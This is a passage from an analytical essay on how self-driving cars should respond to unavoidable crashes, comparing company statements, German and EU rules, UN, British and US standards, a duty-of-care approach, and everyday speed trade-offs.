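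By August 2016, Google's engineers were playing down the trolley problem. According to Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016), Andrew Chatham said that a car facing such a dilemma must have made a mistake earlier, and that the answer was "almost always 'slam on the brakes'", though he didn't say what the exceptions were.

Mercedes came to a similar position after one of its executives said in October 2016 that its self-driving cars would put passengers' lives before bystanders', as an editorial archived on News Sniffer recalls. Critics objected, and Daimler, which then owned Mercedes, denied it and said that neither programmers nor automated systems had any right to weigh the value of human lives. In 2017 the Mercedes safety expert Jochen Haab told an Australian journalist that "the car at the moment will only brake",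 and that it would help with a swerve only if the driver started one. The Motor Report's *Ethics study shows who we would save and kill* explains that he was describing emergency braking in cars with human drivers. His statement is therefore poor evidence of what a driverless Mercedes would do.

In the running example, a car that only brakes would stay in its lane and kill whoever was there, and Németh's later design would do the same. Daimler could fairly say that such a car doesn't weigh anyone's life, but the car still has a rule for how to respond to a crash.

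Waymo talks mainly about prevention. *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (Berk, 2024) reports that David Margines, a product director there, argued that software removes common causes of crashes such as speeding, tiredness and drink. According to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, went further in August 2026, arguing that the dilemma is a myth because in theory a self-driving car could never get into a situation where it can't prevent the accident. The article adds a sceptical "Vraiment?" ("Really?").

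Taken literally, the claim is false. Two months earlier, an SUV rear-ended a Waymo at a red light in Scottsdale, and the Waymo could not have prevented the crash. It is more defensible to say that a car which always drives slowly enough to stop will almost never have to choose between victims. Twohig was speaking as a former employee, so his opinion doesn't tell us what Waymo's software does.

In 2025 an interviewer asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, whether society would accept a death potentially caused by a robot. This was a question about whether people would tolerate some deaths from cars that are safer overall, and someone could say yes to it without having any view on whom a particular car should hit. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) nevertheless took her answer to mean that she was prepared to pull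 the trolley lever.

The statements suggest that cars mostly brake, and that at least one developer gave extra protection to unprotected road users. None mentions age, sex or status. That is weak evidence that the software ignores these traits, because a learned planner may have learned preferences that nobody wrote down, and outsiders can't inspect it. Wayne Simpson of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog told the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, that the public has a right to know whose life a car prioritizes. Otherwise, he warned, companies would program their cars to limit their own liability.

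### The German rules

Germany was the first country to write ethical guidelines for such cars. Its transport minister appointed a commission of fourteen philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and consumer advocates, who spent ten months on the question and tried out self-driving cars themselves, according to Just Auto. Their report, the Federal Ministry of Transport and Digital Infrastructure's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. The first limit below on what a car may do in an unavoidable crash comes from rule 7, and the other three are all parts of rule 9:

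- The car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people.
- It may not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution.
- It may not offset victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People who take part in creating a traffic risk may not sacrifice people who are not involved.

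The commission also thought that a real choice between one life and another depends too much on the situation for anyone to standardise in advance. Christoph Lütge, one of the members, discussed a case much like the running example with Just Auto. He said that a car that must hit either a child or an older person should not decide by their characteristics.

The wording on offsetting victims seems to forbid counting lives and then to allow it, partly because of German constitutional law. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a statute that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state may not kill innocent passengers to save more people on the ground. The commission considered an argument that programming a car is different, because nobody yet knows who the victims will be. Suppose a car must hit either one person crossing alone or two crossing together,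 and each of the three is equally likely to be the one alone. If the car always spares the pair, each person has a one in three chance of dying. If it tosses a coin, each has a one in two chance. Before they know who will be alone, all three should therefore prefer the first rule.

The argument works only if the rule lowers everyone's risk. Someone who always cycles alone will be in the smaller group more often than someone who walks to school with friends, and may gain nothing from the rule. The commission did not reach agreement on this point.

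On 23 August 2017, the German government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving then made some of them binding. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act now requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority when some harm is unavoidable. If every option endangers human life, the system may not weigh people by personal characteristics.

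The statute doesn't mention numbers or fault. In the running example, it forbids a choice based on the pedestrians' ages, but a manufacturer could still argue for sparing the elderly pair because there are two of them, or the child because she is crossing legally. This is why Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, call the law's treatment of moral dilemmas ambiguous, though they credit Germany with the first comprehensive law on self-driving cars.

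### EU rules and the surveyed priorities

In September 2020, a group of experts chaired by Bonnefon published non-binding recommendations for the European Commission. They doubted that anyone could regulate a car's exact behaviour in an unavoidable crash. They proposed that it should instead result from how the car distributes risk throughout its driving, with the aim of making roads safer and reducing inequalities between kinds of road user. For example, a car could leave cyclists more room because they are much more likely than drivers to die in a collision.

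The EU's 2022 technical regulation for fully automated vehicles repeats the German ban on weighing people by personal characteristics and adds that the car may not put its occupants' lives above those of people outside it. That would rule out the policy the Mercedes executive described in 2016 and the egoist setting in Millan Blanquel's proposed dashboard menu, at least where it put passengers first.

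The EU regulation also asks manufacturers to take account of how vulnerable road users are. A car can clearly treat a cyclist as more vulnerable than someone in a van, but it is less clear whether it could treat an 80-year-old as more vulnerable than a 30-year-old. That would be a prediction about injury rather than a judgement about the worth of a life, but it would still rely on age.

The table compares these rules with the nine preferences from the Moral Machine, using the worldwide AMCEs that Paulo and colleagues list. The German column covers both the commission's rules and the statute.

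| Respondents favoured | AMCE | Germany | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | Required | Not stated, though the car must protect people |
| More people over fewer | 0.51 | Unsettled | Not stated |
| Younger over older | 0.49 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Legal crossers over illegal | 0.35 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Higher status over lower | 0.35 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
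| Fitter over less fit | 0.16 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Women over men | 0.12 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | Some support from the commission | Allowed, but not the reverse |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | Not stated | Not stated |

The voting system that Noothigattu and colleagues built from the Moral Machine's data would be illegal in a German car because it considers age, sex and status. Germany's bans on using such traits largely match what people chose when Bigman and Gray gave them the option of equal treatment. Age is the only forbidden preference that was strong in the Moral Machine but had conflicting results in the later surveys.

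### The UN, Britain and the United States

Elsewhere, regulators have mostly compared the car with a good driver, without setting rules for choosing a victim. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works under United Nations guidelines. The guidelines model a "competent and careful" human driver in situations such as another car cutting in, or a vehicle ahead braking or changing lanes to reveal an obstacle. Testers compare the automated car with the model on measures such as the time gap it keeps and the time left before a collision. If the car does better than the model, it counts as safer than such a driver.

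Suryana and colleagues call these situations ethically straightforward, because everyone involved benefits when the car avoids the crash. A car could pass every such test and follow any of the nine preferences.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same standard. Ministers must write safety principles aimed at making automated cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Act doesn't rank possible victims, so it neither requires nor forbids any of the nine preferences, although discrimination laws might forbid some of them. The standard is hard to apply to the running example. A court would probably forgive either choice by a careful driver whose brakes had failed, because the driver had only a second or two to react, but it might be less forgiving of a company that had years to decide.

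The United States has no federal rule on whom a car should hit. In a 2016 policy, NHTSA asked developers to consider ethical questions, including conflicts between the safety of passengers and that of other people. Its 2017 replacement left those questions out. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, but the reports describe what the car did without explaining how the software chose it.

### The duty of care

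Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford, worked with colleagues at Ford on a rule that needs no survey. Their central idea, described in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), is that the social contract already governing human drivers should apply to automated cars too. Traffic laws and court decisions set out that contract, under which everyone on the road owes everyone else a duty of reasonable care.

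Suppose a cyclist rides through a red light into the car's path. The car must still try to avoid him, even though he is at fault. It can brake or break a traffic rule, such as by crossing a solid line into an empty lane. But it may not swerve into an oncoming car, because the people in that car have done nothing wrong and are relying on it to stay on its side. If the car can't avoid the cyclist without endangering somebody else, it brakes as hard as possible and may hit him.

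Under this rule, the car must determine who has right of way and who is already part of the conflict, but it doesn't have to identify anyone or compare the value of their lives. Censi and colleagues' test car behaved in much the same way when its planner prioritized avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault.

How the duty of care applies to the running example depends on which lane the car is in. If it is in lane A, heading for the two elderly people crossing on red, it shouldn't steer into the child, who is crossing legally and isn't yet involved. If it is in lane B, heading for the child, the answer is less clear. The child has right of way, so the car would breach its duty by hitting her. But the car also owes the elderly pair care, and although they are crossing on red, the danger in lane B was caused by the car's brakes and not by them. Gerdes' solution works best when another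 road user created the conflict, but here the fault lies with the car or whoever maintained it.

The duty also applies earlier. A car that checks its brakes and slows down before a crossing might never have to choose, and one whose brakes have failed could still slow down with its motor and warn people with its horn.

The approach has two weaknesses. It ignores numbers, so a car in lane A would stay there even if ten people were crossing on red, although saving more lives was among the strongest preferences in every survey that measured it. It also relies on the car applying the law correctly. Streetsblog USA objects to the example of the cyclist because nearly a dozen American states let cyclists ride through red lights in some circumstances. Software that treats every such cyclist as breaking the contract would be wrong there. Engineers could program each state's rules, but a car would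 have more trouble with the elderly pair who started crossing on green and were too slow to finish before the light changed.

On the other hand, people can predict how a car that follows traffic law will behave, and its manufacturer can defend that behavior in court. This approach fits the German and EU bans on using personal characteristics, and it comes close to the commission's rule against sacrificing uninvolved people.

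### Are these crashes too rare to matter?

Chatham, Twohig and the Mercedes spokesman Bernhard Weidemann all suggest that a well-designed car will hardly ever face such a choice. Some critics add that discussing these choices does harm. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) argues that people overestimate vivid risks and neglect common ones, so linking self-driving cars with deadly trolley cases could delay cars that are safer than human drivers.

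Nobody has measured how often a car has a real choice between victims. American roads had 39,254 deaths in 2024, or 1.19 per 100 million miles, according to *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026). At that rate, the 271.3 million miles that Waymo had driven by June 2026 would have produced about three deaths. If one death in a hundred involved a real choice (an invented figure), Waymo's entire driverless record would be expected to include 0.03 such deaths, so the lack of a clear example in its crash reports is unsurprising.

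For the whole country, the same assumption gives about 390 deaths a year. If driverless cars did all the driving and cut deaths by 90%, there would be about 39. A crash-response rule couldn't prevent most of these, because somebody would usually die whatever the car did. The rarity objection is therefore a good reason to spend more effort on preventing crashes than on ranking victims, but it doesn't justify leaving the rule to chance, since writing "brake and stay in your lane" takes almost no work.

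Another reply is that the choices companies describe as avoiding the dilemma are themselves moral choices. Himmelreich argued in 2018 that philosophers should look at mundane situations instead of trolley cases. Suryana and colleagues give two of his examples, a car approaching a crosswalk that it can't see clearly and a car turning left across oncoming traffic. Human drivers handle these situations by feel, but software has to set the trade-off between safety and speed for every car in the fleet.

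At the crosswalk, parked vans hide the pavement, so the car cannot detect a pedestrian until she is 15 metres ahead. Its software takes half a second to react, and the car then brakes at 7 m/s².

| | At 50 km/h | At 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance needed to stop | 20.7 m | 14.4 m |
| Speed when it reaches the pedestrian | 32 km/h | Stops in time |
| Time to cover 100 m if nobody steps out | 7.2 s | 9.0 s |

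The car avoids the crash at 40 km/h, but at 50 km/h it can't brake in time. Driving at the slower speed adds 1.8 seconds to each trip. If a pedestrian steps out like this once in every million trips, that adds 500 hours to passengers' total travel time for each collision prevented. Whoever sets the speed decides whether preventing the collision is worth the extra time.

Weidemann said that "you wouldn't go at a speed where you could not stop", but nobody drives quite like that. In a comment that Ethics Alarms quotes, Goodall pointed out that a car would have to slow to a crawl beside every pedestrian on the pavement to be sure of never hitting one who jumped out. Driving at any practical speed puts people outside the car at some risk for the convenience of those inside. Planetizen's *Macabre Ethical Dilemmas* makes the same point about driving in general, and notes that there was no sign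 of a dilemma in the Tesla crash of May 2016, the first known death in a car that was controlling its own steering and speed. The car and its driver both failed to slow down for a truck turning across their path.

Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 experts, twelve from universities and six from industry, about what should guide these everyday decisions. The experts watched a video of an automated car taking a passenger to an important meeting. The car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into it. The car can cross the lines illegally, pass too close to the cyclist, or stay behind and make the passenger late.

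The experts consistently put safety first and were flexible about the traffic rule. They disagreed more about efficiency, comfort and what the public would accept. From their answers, Suryana and colleagues derived a framework in which a car may depart from the letter of the law, within limits and with a justification, when following it would undermine something more important. The answers show that people who know the technology think a car needs some way to rank safety, legality and delay on an ordinary commute. The sample was eighteen experts, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, so the study can't establish what the public wants.

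This reply answers the rarity objection, but it doesn't show that the Moral Machine's answers are useful. An engineer can't use preferences between children and pensioners to decide how fast a car should approach a crosswalk. Changing lane position at least moves risk from one road user to another, as in the statistical trolley problems described earlier. Slowing down usually makes everyone safer and only adds travel time, which the Moral Machine didn't ask about.

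A crash in January 2026 involved both kinds of decision. A child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, and a driverless Waymo hit her, causing minor injuries. The company said the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Using a model, it estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been driving cautiously enough outside a school at drop-off time.
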